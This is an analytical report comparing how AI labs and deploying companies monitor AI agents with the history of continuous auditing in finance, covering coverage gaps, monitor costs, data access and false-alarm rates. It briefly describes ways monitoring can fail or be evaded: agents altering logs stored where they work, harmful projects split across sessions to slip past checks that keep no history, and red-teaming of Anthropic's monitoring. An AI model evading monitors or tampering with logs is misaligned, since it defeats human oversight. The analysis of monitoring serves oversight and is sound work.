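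OpenAI's monitor can use a hosted model's reasoning even if the deployer never receives it, which partly makes up for the deployer's lack of access. But the monitor probably has little information about the deployer's own rules. For example, a company might let its purchasing agent approve orders up to $5,000. If the agent approved one for $7,000, the lab's monitor would have no basis for flagging it unless the limit appeared somewhere in the session, so the company would need its own check.

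### What other labs disclose

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model might undermine the work it does, and an appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. With Anthropic's cooperation, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since patched, and concluded that none severely undermined the report's main claims. These findings support the description of the monitoring but do not establish what share of its agent activity Anthropic monitors.

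Anthropic also has an automated control for coding agents, called auto mode, which decides whether an agent's next action should go ahead. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, attacked auto mode in a pilot exercise described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026).

Google DeepMind's published work on probes shows that the company monitors some customer requests, but not whether Google also monitors the agents its own engineers use, since these are different systems with different purposes. A lab's public documents can understate or overstate how much it monitors. A company may monitor its agents without publishing anything about it, perhaps because details would help an attacker or because no one has asked. It may also publish a high figure for one activity while leaving another unmonitored, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2026. If Meta, xAI or one of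 the leading Chinese labs has disclosed nothing about internal monitoring, outsiders should record its practice as unknown, not absent.

Outside testing helps more than disclosure alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily allowed some. Labs with weaker monitoring have less reason to allow it, so the published reviews probably make monitoring across the industry look better than it is.

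### What deployers can count as monitoring

Deployers can now monitor an agent by running their own software on its outputs and actions, switching on a control that the lab supplies, or using a hosted model that the lab already monitors. The last option requires no decision from the deployer. Continuous auditing had no real equivalent to this, because someone at each company had to buy or build the software, connect it to the company's systems and write the rules.

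Asking whether a company "monitors its AI agents" is therefore as ambiguous as asking whether it has continuous auditing. One company may answer yes because its security team reads alerts every morning, and another because its supplier runs a monitor that nobody at the company has configured. It is more useful to ask whether the company can list all the agents it is running, whether it can stop one while it is working, whether a named person has the authority to do so, and whether any agent can act on an automated check without a person's approval.

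A company could do well on the last question and badly on the first two. With a feature such as auto mode, software approves or blocks each action, so the agent seldom waits for a person. That may be safer than asking an inattentive employee to click "approve" two hundred times a day. But a company without a list of its agents cannot tell which of them run with the control switched on.

The fact that labs offer a monitoring feature is weak evidence that many deployers use it, since auditing software was available but adopted slowly. Survey figures on agent monitoring need the same caution as those on auditing, especially when the sponsor sells security or monitoring software and so benefits from a finding that most companies have lost track of their agents.

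### How the pace compares with auditing

About seventeen years after AT&T built its prototype, only 13% of the companies in PwC's survey had a fully operational continuous auditing programme. OpenAI took about six months to go from monitoring its coding agents to monitoring training runs and customers' agents. It also went from reviewing finished sessions to stopping live ones, which AT&T's developers had left for a later phase.

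This comparison makes AI monitoring look more widespread than it may be, though, because it compares a leading developer with ordinary companies. OpenAI's closest counterpart in auditing is AT&T, a technically strong organisation that built a tool for its own systems. OpenAI has gone further than AT&T did with its prototype, but AT&T's early start was a poor predictor of what other companies would do, and OpenAI's may be too.

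Incidents partly explain the speed of adoption. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards after the long-running model misbehaved and expanded them again after the Hugging Face incident, much as the company fined for bribery built its purchasing monitor after prosecutors contacted it. But OpenAI was already monitoring nearly all its coding agents in March. By then its staff had a direct interest in knowing how the models behaved, because the results could help improve the product. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, treats monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure whether a model behaves as intended. Organisations that planned continuous monitoring in 2011 had a similar motive.

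AI monitoring also requires far fewer organisations to act than continuous auditing did. Each company had to adopt continuous auditing separately, while a lab that monitors a hosted model covers all of that model's customers at once. Open-weight models are the exception, because a deployer that runs one on its own computers gets only the monitoring it sets up itself. Monitoring could therefore be near-universal for agents on a few hosted models and rare elsewhere.

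High monitoring coverage may be hard to maintain. In KPMG's surveys, the automated share of controls fell, probably because companies kept adding other controls. Coverage at labs could fall in the same way as they add new kinds of agents, tools and training. Monitors may also catch less of what they cover. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

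## Costs that come first and benefits that come late

OpenAI could extend its monitoring within months partly because it already had the agents' records, the computers and the engineers. An internal audit department usually has to pay for an automated check up front and may wait years for the benefit. AI monitors are often easier to set up but cost more to run, because a model has to process every session it checks.

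### What an automated check costs

A company has to build an automated check, run it, maintain it and pay the people who use it. Building starts before anyone writes a rule for the check. The IIA's *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing* lists setting a strategy and acquiring data as the first key steps, and both take staff time.

Running costs depend on the kind of check. A computer can compare a few thousand invoices in seconds, so the duplicate-invoice check costs almost nothing to run. A language-model monitor that reads long agent sessions can add noticeably to the computing bill. Upkeep means repairing a check after something around it changes. Staff costs come mostly from the time people spend answering alerts, and they can exceed all the other costs.

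### When an automated test pays for itself

KPMG's *Seize the future* (2025), a paper on using AI agents for SOX work, estimates that a company using older tools might need 50 hours or more to build, test and deploy an automated test of one control. A person could often do the same test by hand in about 10 hours. KPMG doesn't explain how it arrived at these rough figures, and it has a reason to make the older tools look bad because it sells the AI agents it recommends instead. If the true building time were 25 hours, all the waits below would be half as long.

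If each automated test still needs *m* hours of human upkeep, it saves 10 − *m* hours, and the company recovers its 50 hours after 50/(10 − *m*) tests.

| Upkeep per test | Tests to break even | If tested yearly | If tested quarterly | If tested monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 5 | 5 years | 15 months | 5 months |
| 5 hours | 10 | 10 years | 2½ years | 10 months |
| 8 hours | 25 | 25 years | 6¼ years | 25 months |
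| 10 hours or more | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Upkeep can easily reach these levels. KPMG reports that even minor changes in how people performed a control, or in the format of the evidence, often stopped automated tests from running in later periods. For example, a test might check that a manager approved each payment before it went out, using the date in the sixth column of a report. If a software upgrade adds a column, a human tester would still find the date in seconds, but the automated test would stop, or read the wrong column and report hundreds of violations. Someone then has to find the cause, rewrite the test and try it on old cases. If this takes 16 hours and happens at every second test, *m* is 8.

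The monthly column assumes that staff would otherwise do the test by hand every month, which is rare. Nearly two-thirds of the companies in KPMG's 2025 SOX survey tested in two phases a year. If a company replaces one manual test a year with twelve automated ones, it saves only 10 hours of work before upkeep, so upkeep has to stay below 50 minutes per test to save any time. The company would also find errors sooner, a benefit not included in the hours saved.

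Frequent testing spreads the repair work over more runs, because an upgrade breaks a test once whether the test runs monthly or yearly. If repairs take 8 hours a year, automating a test that staff already do monthly would recover the setup time in under six months. For a yearly test, it would take 25 years. The best candidates for automation are therefore controls that staff test often and that seldom change.

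### Three years before risks fell

Continuous auditing is supposed to reduce errors and fraud as well as save hours. In *Patience is Key*, Eulerich, Fligge and colleagues (2025) studied how long those reductions took, using field data from a multinational company that the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes as a global food retailer. They examined two possible reasons for the slow uptake of continuous auditing: that its benefits take time to appear, and that it reduces some risks more than others.

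The evidence supported both explanations. Eulerich and colleagues found that significant reductions in risk took about three years to appear. The improvement for each additional year of use ranged from 0% to 51.6%, depending on the risk.

The delay is plausible because an alert doesn't reduce risk until someone traces the error to its cause and changes the procedure, and staff follow the new one. But results from one retailer can't show whether three years is typical. This company also kept its system long enough for researchers to measure the effect, and companies that gave up early may have had worse experiences.

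A typical pilot would probably miss such a benefit. A manager reviewing the results after twelve months would see little change on average, and one who picked a risk at the 0% end of the range might see none after five years. The American Accounting Association warns that unrealistic expectations could lead companies to abandon promising systems too early.

### Internal audit budgets

A project that takes three years to show results needs funding in about three annual budgets. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), published by the IIA, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025.

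| Share of internal audit departments | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cut in the past year | 11% | 19% |
| Budget increase in the past year | 34% | 23–24% |
| Funding "not sufficient" | 22% | 30% |

A project with no results yet is easy to cut. If every department had the same independent chance of a cut each year, about 30% would have at least one in three years at the 2024 rate, and 47% at the 2025 rate. The true figures are probably lower, because the same struggling organisations tend to make cuts repeatedly.

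Most departments are also small. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 86% of survey respondents had the equivalent of 1 to 24 full-time auditors, and that 18% had lost staff in 2025. The companies in KPMG's SOX survey had an average of 546 key controls. At 50 hours each, automating all the tests would take 27,300 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work, while testing every control once by hand would take about 3 years. No company would automate every test, but automating even a tenth of them would take one auditor a year and a half.

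Lack of money doesn't fully explain why monitoring tools go undeployed, though. Financial services had the healthiest budgets in the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, with increases at 40% of departments and cuts at only 9%. Yet most of the financial institutions in RMA's 2025 survey had automated less than a fifth of their controls. And in 2011, only 17% of the companies without continuous auditing gave lack of funds as a reason.

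### What AI monitors cost to run

Anthropic has published detailed cost figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. It also led the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a team with many of the same members, wrote that these costs had limited the system's viability. They compared four designs:

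| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of the request and the answer | 100% | 0.019 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 |
| A small model checks everything, a larger one checks what it flags | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| An activation probe checks everything, a larger model checks what it flags | 3.5% | 0.005 |

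These rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses. The last three counts are too small to rank those designs with any confidence, but the cost savings are much clearer.

Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, with the updated larger model alone cutting the cost of checking every exchange to about a third. Much of the rest came from running that model on very little of the traffic. A two-stage system costs as much as its first stage plus the cost of running the second stage on everything, multiplied by the share of traffic it receives. In the third design, the small model cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the total was roughly 33% + 10%, or 43% of the cost of running the same larger model on everything. In the fourth design, the probe cost almost nothing and passed on 5.5%, so the total fell to about 5.5%.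 This is about an eighth of the third design's total, in line with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, with refusals of harmless requests at 0.05%. The same monitor would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. The 1% figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% for monitoring its own training runs and tests, where automated investigators examine long sequences of actions.

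Monitoring a long session takes a lot of computation when the monitor rereads everything before each new action. If a session has 100 actions of similar length, one review at the end processes the text of 100 actions, but a review before every action processes the text of 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 100 = 5,050 actions in total. Developers can avoid much of this computation by storing earlier results, sending the monitor only part of the session, or skipping safe actions.

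Anthropic's auto mode uses all three methods. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For other actions, a model first decides only whether to flag the action, then reasons at length about those it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first step flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, so the system could skip the longer reasoning for most of them.

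### Delay

A monitor that approves actions in advance also takes time. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that each check adds a round trip to the server before the action runs. If each check took two seconds, 300 checks would add ten minutes to a session. Someone waiting for the result would probably notice the delay, though someone who leaves an agent running overnight wouldn't.

Chat has a stricter limit on delay, because users expect an answer to start appearing immediately. A monitor that needed the complete answer would keep users from seeing any of it until the model had finished writing. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to update its classification at every word or word fragment, so that it could stop an answer partway through.

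Reviewing a session afterwards avoids the delay but can come too late, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

### Who pays and who benefits

A company that catches a duplicate payment keeps the money, but Constitutional Classifiers mainly protect people a weapon might harm, few of whom are Anthropic's customers or shareholders. Anthropic and its customers bear the computing cost and put up with mistaken refusals.

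Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. The incident would cost the lab $20 million and everyone else $500 million. On average, the monitor would save $5.2 million a year, of which only $200,000 would go to the lab. It is well worth having, but a lab that considered only its own finances wouldn't pay for it.

Anthropic did fund the first classifiers, although they required almost a quarter more computing. Sharma and colleagues did the work under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that Anthropic wrote for itself. Such commitments can lead a lab to spend money on protecting outsiders, but each lab decides what to promise. An OpenAI researcher wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that other labs seemed to be doing worse on monitoring resources, coverage and capability.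 The researcher was judging competitors from outside, but one would expect uneven spending when each lab sets its own level.

Users have much better incentives to adopt auto mode, because it mostly protects their own files and systems. It also saves them time from the first day, since the agent no longer stops to ask permission for each action. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). These customers chose to adopt it, so some of the difference may come from how they already differed from other customers.

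Auto mode appears to improve safety as well. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and showed each tester one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, but the gap is large. A deployer can get both benefits almost at once, whereas the food retailer waited three years for its risks to fall.

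Anthropic then removed most of the direct cost to customers. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a small effect on cost and delay. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans and stopped charging those users for the checks. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic, large customers don't pay for separate checks when its servers review actions as part of the session, but some set-ups still fall back to checks that Anthropic bills for. Anthropic can spread the cost across its prices, and it gains when customers trust agents with longer tasks.

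A deployer also avoids having to build a monitor. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who had begun building one. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. The engineer shelved it when auto mode came out. Garner Health, another customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and needed little tuning. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, so they are weak evidence of how often adoption goes this smoothly.

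### Whether cheaper models remove the barrier

If running an agent and running its monitor both become half as expensive, monitoring still adds the same percentage to the cost of the agent. That percentage falls only when the monitor becomes cheaper relative to the agent, as it did when Anthropic put a probe in front of its classifier. It can rise if a lab insists on a monitor as capable as the agent, which was OpenAI's policy for its coding agents in March. Companies may also run far more agents as model prices fall, so the total monitoring bill could grow.

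Auditing has more to gain from cheap models, because they could reduce both building time and upkeep. A language model can usually find the approval date even after someone has moved the column. If building a test took 10 hours and upkeep took 2, the company would save time overall by the second run. But if an auditor had to spend another 6 hours checking the model's work each time, the company would need five runs to break even.

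In 2025, KPMG expected AI agents to overcome many of the old problems but called control testing one of the hardest jobs for them to do at scale. Controls vary widely, as does the evidence people keep for them. Some tests also depend on judgements that nobody has clearly defined, such as whether a manager reviewed a report carefully or just signed it. Models have improved greatly since KPMG wrote this and can handle more variety, but a company still has to decide what counts as a careful review.

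KPMG suggests that companies may save more by automating controls than by automating the testing of them, since performing a control often takes much longer than testing it. Cheaper software would do less to shorten the delay before risk falls if most of that delay comes from changing how people work.

### Predictions for labs and deployers

Cost alone is unlikely to stop labs from monitoring their hosted models. They will probably run a cheap filter over nearly all customer traffic, at an added cost of a few percent or less, and use expensive models only on what it flags. Monitoring internal agents and training runs will cost more, perhaps close to OpenAI's 20%, as long as labs consider that work especially risky.

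When computing power is short, labs will probably save money on monitoring in ways that don't change their published coverage. A lab could send fewer cases to the expensive second stage, use a smaller model there, or show the monitor less of each session, and still report that it monitors 99% of traffic. Outsiders would learn more from the share of sessions that reach the second stage and the computing power spent on each. Labs will probably spend less on monitoring that mainly protects outsiders if they have made no commitment to it and no law requires it.

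Most deployers will use whatever monitor their lab supplies, especially if it is free and on by default. They will adopt it fastest where it replaces approvals that employees now give by hand, because they will see the time saved within days. A monitor that only adds another review will spread more slowly.

Monitors for a company's own rules, such as a purchasing agent's $5,000 limit, will also spread slowly. Someone at the company has to build them and then repair them whenever the agent or its tools change, much as auditors had to repair their automated tests. Companies with small audit or security teams will often put this off, and some that do build a monitor will drop it at the next budget cut. If a company judges its monitor after one year by the number of serious incidents it prevented, there will often be too few incidents to tell whether the monitor worked.

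## Getting the data to the monitor

Cheaper software doesn't help if a check has no data to work on. An auditor can often describe a check in one sentence and then spend months arranging access to the records it needs. Labs have less of this problem because they hold their own agents' records, but deployers have much the same problem as auditors.

### Why a simple check can be hard to feed

Suppose an auditor wants to flag any payment to a supplier whose bank account belongs to an employee, since the employee may have invented the supplier. The check needs payments from the accounting system, suppliers' bank details from the purchasing system and employees' bank details from payroll. If purchasing stores account numbers with spaces and payroll exports a spreadsheet that drops leading zeros, the two records of the same account won't match until someone writes code to convert them. A company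 that has bought two competitors and kept their systems may have nine systems to connect instead of three. One of those competitors may still approve new suppliers on paper. The head of payroll may also reasonably refuse to release bank details, to protect employees' privacy.

*Transferring Continuous Auditing to the Digital Age* (Kiesow, Schomaker and Thomas, 2016) reviews 94 articles on continuous auditing and describes the technical work it requires. Some accounting systems have interfaces that let other software read the data automatically, while others need custom code to extract it. Someone then has to convert the data to a common form and load it into a separate database. The work can disrupt the client's business, and many audit firms don't have the staff or expertise to do it.

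Access can be slow even when the data's owners cooperate. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015) quotes an internal audit manager who generally had little trouble getting data from the IT department: "The biggest challenge really is the time it takes to get it." A two-week wait is tolerable for a yearly audit, but a daily check needs a permanent connection to the data.

Those connections also have to keep working. Companies in KPMG's 2025 survey had an average of 40 systems in scope for SOX 404. If a check drew on 40 data feeds and each independently worked on 99% of days, all 40 would work on about 67% of days. A broken feed is easy to miss because a check that receives no payments raises no alerts, which looks the same as a day without errors. AT&T's system had a separate alarm level for its own faults, and any monitor needs something similar.

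### Embedded code and separate layers

An auditor can put code inside the company's system or read its data from outside. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018), a reprint of a 1989 paper, demonstrates the first approach with embedded audit modules. These are sections of code within a program that continuously capture information auditors need. In the supplier example, a module could compare bank accounts as soon as a clerk enters a new supplier. The second approach uses a separate monitoring layer, which applies the auditor's rules on its own computer and can typically read the company's data but not change it.

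The people who run a system have reason to object to embedded monitoring code, because a fault in that code could slow or stop the whole program, and they have to retest the code after every upgrade. AT&T's developers therefore started with copies of existing reports, although Vasarhelyi expected that more intrusive monitoring could audit more.

A separate layer is safer for the running system, and the staff who administer that system can't easily change the auditor's rules. But it usually receives data later, can't stop a payment by itself, and misses anything the extract leaves out. It may also create a second copy of sensitive data, which security staff may oppose.

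Both designs cause problems for external auditors because they require extra software on the client's side. Kiesow and colleagues point out that an audit firm that helps design and maintain this software may compromise its independence. The software is also usually tied to one audit firm, so a client that changes firms may have to start again. EU reforms made this problem more pressing by requiring companies to change audit firms periodically.

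Kiesow and colleagues propose an independent service provider that would extract and store the client's data, then run rules written by the audit firm. If the client changed audit firms, the new firm could take over the existing connections. Kiesow and colleagues argue for this design on theoretical grounds and did not test it. A likely objection is that the provider would attract thieves because it would hold the financial records of many companies.

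In a review of 94 publications, only 20 described an implementation, and none offered a reference model that an auditor could apply to different clients. Even general audit software needed adapting to each organisation, so one company's success did little to reduce the work for the next.

### The Siemens pilot

Siemens tried the separate design in its US internal IT audit department. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published 2006) describes an independent system with read-only access to the company's main business software. According to Walker, Siemens used SAP for this throughout its operations. Auditing one site took almost 70 person-days, and Siemens estimated that it could audit each site only once every two years, which was not often enough to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley.

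The audit group first estimated that it could automate 25% of its audit actions, but raised the figure to 68% after working through them. If every action took the same time, automating 68% would cut the manual work at a site from 70 person-days to about 22, compared with about 52 under the first estimate. Walker takes these figures from the 2012 interview study by Vasarhelyi and co-authors. According to Walker, the original pilot paper similarly found that half of the controls needed little or no change to work with the new system, and that about a quarter more could work after redesign. Both sets of figures are second-hand and they count different things, but both suggest that Siemens could automate well over half of the work.

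Alles and colleagues concluded that people had "grossly underestimated" how much of auditors' procedures and judgement could become formal rules. To save time and money, the team followed the existing audit programme closely, but it still had to separate the parts that software could do from those that required a person. For example, a manual procedure might tell an auditor to interview an administrator and decide whether too many people can approve payments. Software can do part of this work by listing everyone with permission both to create a supplier and to pay one, so the auditor has to judge only the names on that list.

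Siemens was an unusually favourable place to try this. An IT audit mostly concerns settings that a computer already stores, Siemens had one main system to connect, and three doctoral students on the team worked on the implementation. A company with paper approvals, a dozen accounting systems and no visiting researchers would probably automate much less.

In *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018, first published in 2008), Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi draw lessons from pilots at two major firms. They were optimistic about adoption, citing PwC's 2006 survey, and described continuous auditing as a rare case of researchers leading a major change in practice. The leading role of researchers may be one reason it spread slowly, since few companies could bring in a research team to connect their systems.

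Data access didn't prevent Siemens from monitoring on a much larger scale. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) reports that software from another supplier, ACL, was monitoring purchases and payments in more than 250 Siemens units, with worldwide installation due by the end of the year. Siemens was then under pressure from US authorities to meet standards for transparency and compliance. Purchasing is a fairly standard process, so its data was easier to connect than that of many other processes. Still, the speed of the rollout suggests technical barriers to data access are much easier to overcome when senior management needs the result.

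### A survey of 277 auditors

In *Barriers and Enablers to Auditors Accepting Generalized Audit Software*, Bradford and Henderson (2017) surveyed 277 auditors about programs that extract and analyse a company's data. "System problems" significantly discouraged auditors from using the programs. These included difficulty extracting data, poor documentation and software that didn't work as promised. Difficulty extracting data appeared to be the most serious, especially for financial auditors.

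All the respondents already used such software, and most had done so for more than two years. The sample therefore excluded auditors who had never tried it and those who had given up because they couldn't get the data. Even these experienced users mainly used the software to select samples of records, although it can examine every record.

System problems were a bigger obstacle for external auditors than for internal ones. One respondent blamed this on the large accounting firms' reluctance to change their methods. Another reason may be that external auditors have to extract data from different systems for each client.

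Bradford and Henderson also argue that barriers and encouragements work differently. Difficulty getting data can make an auditor reject a tool, but easy access may not persuade anyone to use it, because users already expect it. Better data connections may therefore be necessary for wider monitoring but not sufficient.

Data access wasn't the most common complaint in every survey. Respondents to the one published in Compact most often said they knew too little about the available tools. The two problems overlap, since Compact counts data extraction as a basic part of any such tool, and a buyer can't easily judge a tool without knowing whether it will connect to the company's systems.

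### What labs can collect

A lab holds its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so it can record activations as well as actions and reasoning text. Every request to a model on the lab's central servers passes through equipment the lab controls, so the lab can count the requests handled, compare that count with the number that reached the monitor, and investigate any difference.

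Coverage is more likely to fail where engineers bypass the standard set-up, as in the custom and local set-ups that accounted for most of OpenAI's unmonitored 0.1% in March. A small gap like this can contain a disproportionate share of the problems. Suppose 99,900 sessions run in the standard set-up and one in 1,000 goes wrong, while 100 run unmonitored in custom set-ups and one in ten goes wrong. The unmonitored sessions would make up 0.1% of the total but about 9% of the problems.

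The records also need protection from the agents. Walker warns that an administrator who both runs the logging system and reviews the logs could manipulate them. A coding agent with broad permissions could do the same if its logs are stored on the machine where it works. The lab should therefore copy the logs, as the session runs, to a place where the agent can't change them.

### What deployers can collect

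A deployer might use one vendor's coding agent, another's customer service agent and a third agent that comes with its office software. To check that no agent sends customer records outside the company, the deployer needs logs from all three. The vendors may record different events, keep them for different periods and use different names for the same action. If the models are hosted, the deployer usually gets neither their raw reasoning nor their activations.

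As in auditing, deployers can choose between embedded and separate designs. A check embedded in the agent program, such as Anthropic's auto mode, does nothing when an employee uses a different agent. A separate gateway, a server that relays requests between the company's agents and the models they use, can cover several vendors, but it records only what passes through it. If an agent writes a program that deletes files an hour later, the gateway may have a copy of the program but no record of the deletion.

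A deployer may not even know which tools its staff use. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an analysis by Reco, which sells AI security products. Reco found that IT departments oversaw only 20% of the AI tools at the large enterprises whose data it examined. For small and medium-sized businesses, it estimated 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees, or about 20 in a company of 50.

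These figures count tools, not how much people use them. If a company's staff used 100 AI tools and the 20 approved ones handled 95% of the work, the company could oversee most of its AI activity and still match Reco's 20%. But the other 5% could matter a great deal if it included someone pasting customer records into an unknown service.

Reco also examined 500 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to data and tools. Half could run commands on a computer, and more than eight in ten could read or write local files. Just over a quarter accepted connections over a network, while the rest ran locally. A company that monitors only its network could therefore miss much of what these servers do, and would also need monitoring software on employees' machines. Half of the networked servers required no authentication, so even a complete record of their activity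 might not show who had used them.

### Contracts that prevent storage

Some business customers have contracts under which the vendor doesn't store their requests or the model's answers after processing them. These arrangements, often called zero data retention, appeal to organisations such as hospitals and banks because the vendor can't leak or misuse data it no longer has.

The vendor can still monitor such a customer during a session, since real-time checks like OpenAI's don't inherently require long-term storage. Later work is much harder, because if a monitor misses an incident, the vendor's investigators can't go back to the session to find out why or use it to improve the monitor.

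The vendor may also miss problems that develop over many sessions. Suppose someone splits a harmful project into 30 ordinary-looking requests and sends one a day. A check that keeps no data from earlier days would evaluate each request alone and might approve all 30.

A contract can reduce this gap by letting the vendor keep sessions a classifier flags, or just the classifier's results. Neither option helps with sessions the classifier wrongly passed. The customer can keep its own logs, but then it has to store the sensitive data and find someone to review it. Customers with the strictest privacy terms may therefore need their own monitoring most.

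### Common log formats

If every agent recorded its work in the same format, a deployer could connect a new agent to the monitor without writing new conversion code. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, has conventions for recording requests to AI models and the tools that agents use. MCP also helps by giving agents a standard way to connect to tools, but it doesn't ensure that anyone records what passes through the connection.

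Products can follow the same format and still record very different amounts. OpenTelemetry's conventions make the text of prompts and answers optional, partly because it may be sensitive. One agent might record that it called an email tool at 10:42, while another also records the recipient and the message. An engineer could use either log to find a slow connection, but would need the second to discover that an agent had sent a customer list to a competitor.

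Earlier attempts at common reporting systems suggest that adoption takes time. Walker describes CyberScope, a US government tool that collected federal agencies' security audit data in one place. It spread more slowly than its developers had hoped because it was hard to make systems work together, translate their data and match related records. In auditing, Kiesow and colleagues found that XBRL, a standard format for business reports, still had to be adapted to each platform and organisation. AI agents have an advantage because a few large vendors could adopt a format for many customers at once. Each customer would still have to decide what to record and connect the agent's actions to its own systems.

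### Predictions for labs and deployers

Labs will probably keep coverage close to complete on their standard systems. Gaps will appear when they start a new kind of training, give agents a new type of tool, or let a team run a model on separate computers. Many of these gaps will be brief, but an outside reviewer should look for them first. A reviewer will learn more from a list of everywhere the lab's models run than from an average coverage figure.

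Deployers' data will be much less complete. Those that use one vendor's agents, or send all their agents' traffic through one gateway, will start monitoring sooner because they have fewer connections to build. Companies with many vendors will often monitor their coding agents but not the AI features in other software. Many will not be able to accurately list the tools their staff use.

Companies will probably adopt common log formats first to track costs and faults, which doesn't require the full text of each session. Many deployers will then have records of nearly everything their approved agents do, but too little detail to tell whether an agent followed its instructions. Companies under pressure from a regulator or a recent incident will add this detail much faster, as Siemens did with its purchasing data.

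## False alarms and the people who answer them

A company that monitors every transaction or agent session usually gets more alerts than its staff can review. An auditor who tests 25 payments by hand may find two that need explaining, while software that tests every payment can flag thousands. *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022) describes an experiment in which mock jurors heard that auditors had tested every revenue transaction and flagged 5% as exceptions. At that rate, a company with 200,000 sales a year would have 10,000 exceptions. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work, and many of the exceptions would turn out to be harmless.

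### A million agent runs a day

Suppose a lab's agents complete a million runs a day, and one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong. That makes 100 bad runs and 999,900 good ones. Even a monitor that catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones would produce 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones each day. Reviewing all 10,094 alerts at five minutes each would take 841 hours, or about 105 people working eight-hour days.

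| Good runs wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% | 16 |

If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs the monitor catches and *f* the share of good runs it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When bad runs are rare, half the alerts are real only if *f* is about as small as *pd*, which is 0.0095% here, so false alarms have to be about as rare as bad runs. Catching more of the bad runs hardly changes the workload, because a monitor that caught all 100 would add only five real alerts to the 9,999 false ones.

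The same monitor can look excellent when researchers test it on equal numbers of good and bad runs, because 99% of its alerts will then be real.

### What staff do with too many alerts

Suppose the lab has four reviewers who can each check 96 alerts a day, or 384 in total. If they pick alerts at random from the 10,094, they will find on average three or four of the 95 real ones, which is fewer than one per reviewer per day. A reviewer in that position soon expects the next alert to be false and spends less time on it.

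The lab could leave the other 9,710 alerts unread and still have 100% coverage on paper. It could also raise the monitor's threshold for flagging a run. Suppose this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, but also the detection rate from 95% to 60%. The reviewers now get 160 alerts a day, more than a third of them real, and can finish by mid-afternoon. The lab also misses 40 bad runs a day instead of 5, but its alert statistics will show only the improvement. Managers who see a large review bill and few discoveries may eventually switch the monitor off or silence the rules that produce the most alerts.

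Unread alerts can also hurt a company later. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko describe a mock-jury experiment by Lowe and colleagues in which an audit had missed a serious misstatement. When the auditors' software had flagged the transactions in question, jurors more readily imagined a different outcome. An auditor who expects to leave most alerts unread may therefore prefer not to generate them.

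### Experiments with auditors

False alarms also affect how auditors treat the alerts they do review. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with practising auditors who received red flags from a data analysis tool. They varied how often the tool raised false alarms and whether auditors were consistently rewarded for scepticism, meaning a willingness to question the evidence and investigate further. Auditors were less sceptical when the false-alarm rate was higher.

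Dismissing alerts is partly sensible, since an alert from a tool that is usually wrong is probably wrong too. But the auditor reviews alerts to find the ones that are correct, and a habit of dismissing them makes those easy to miss.

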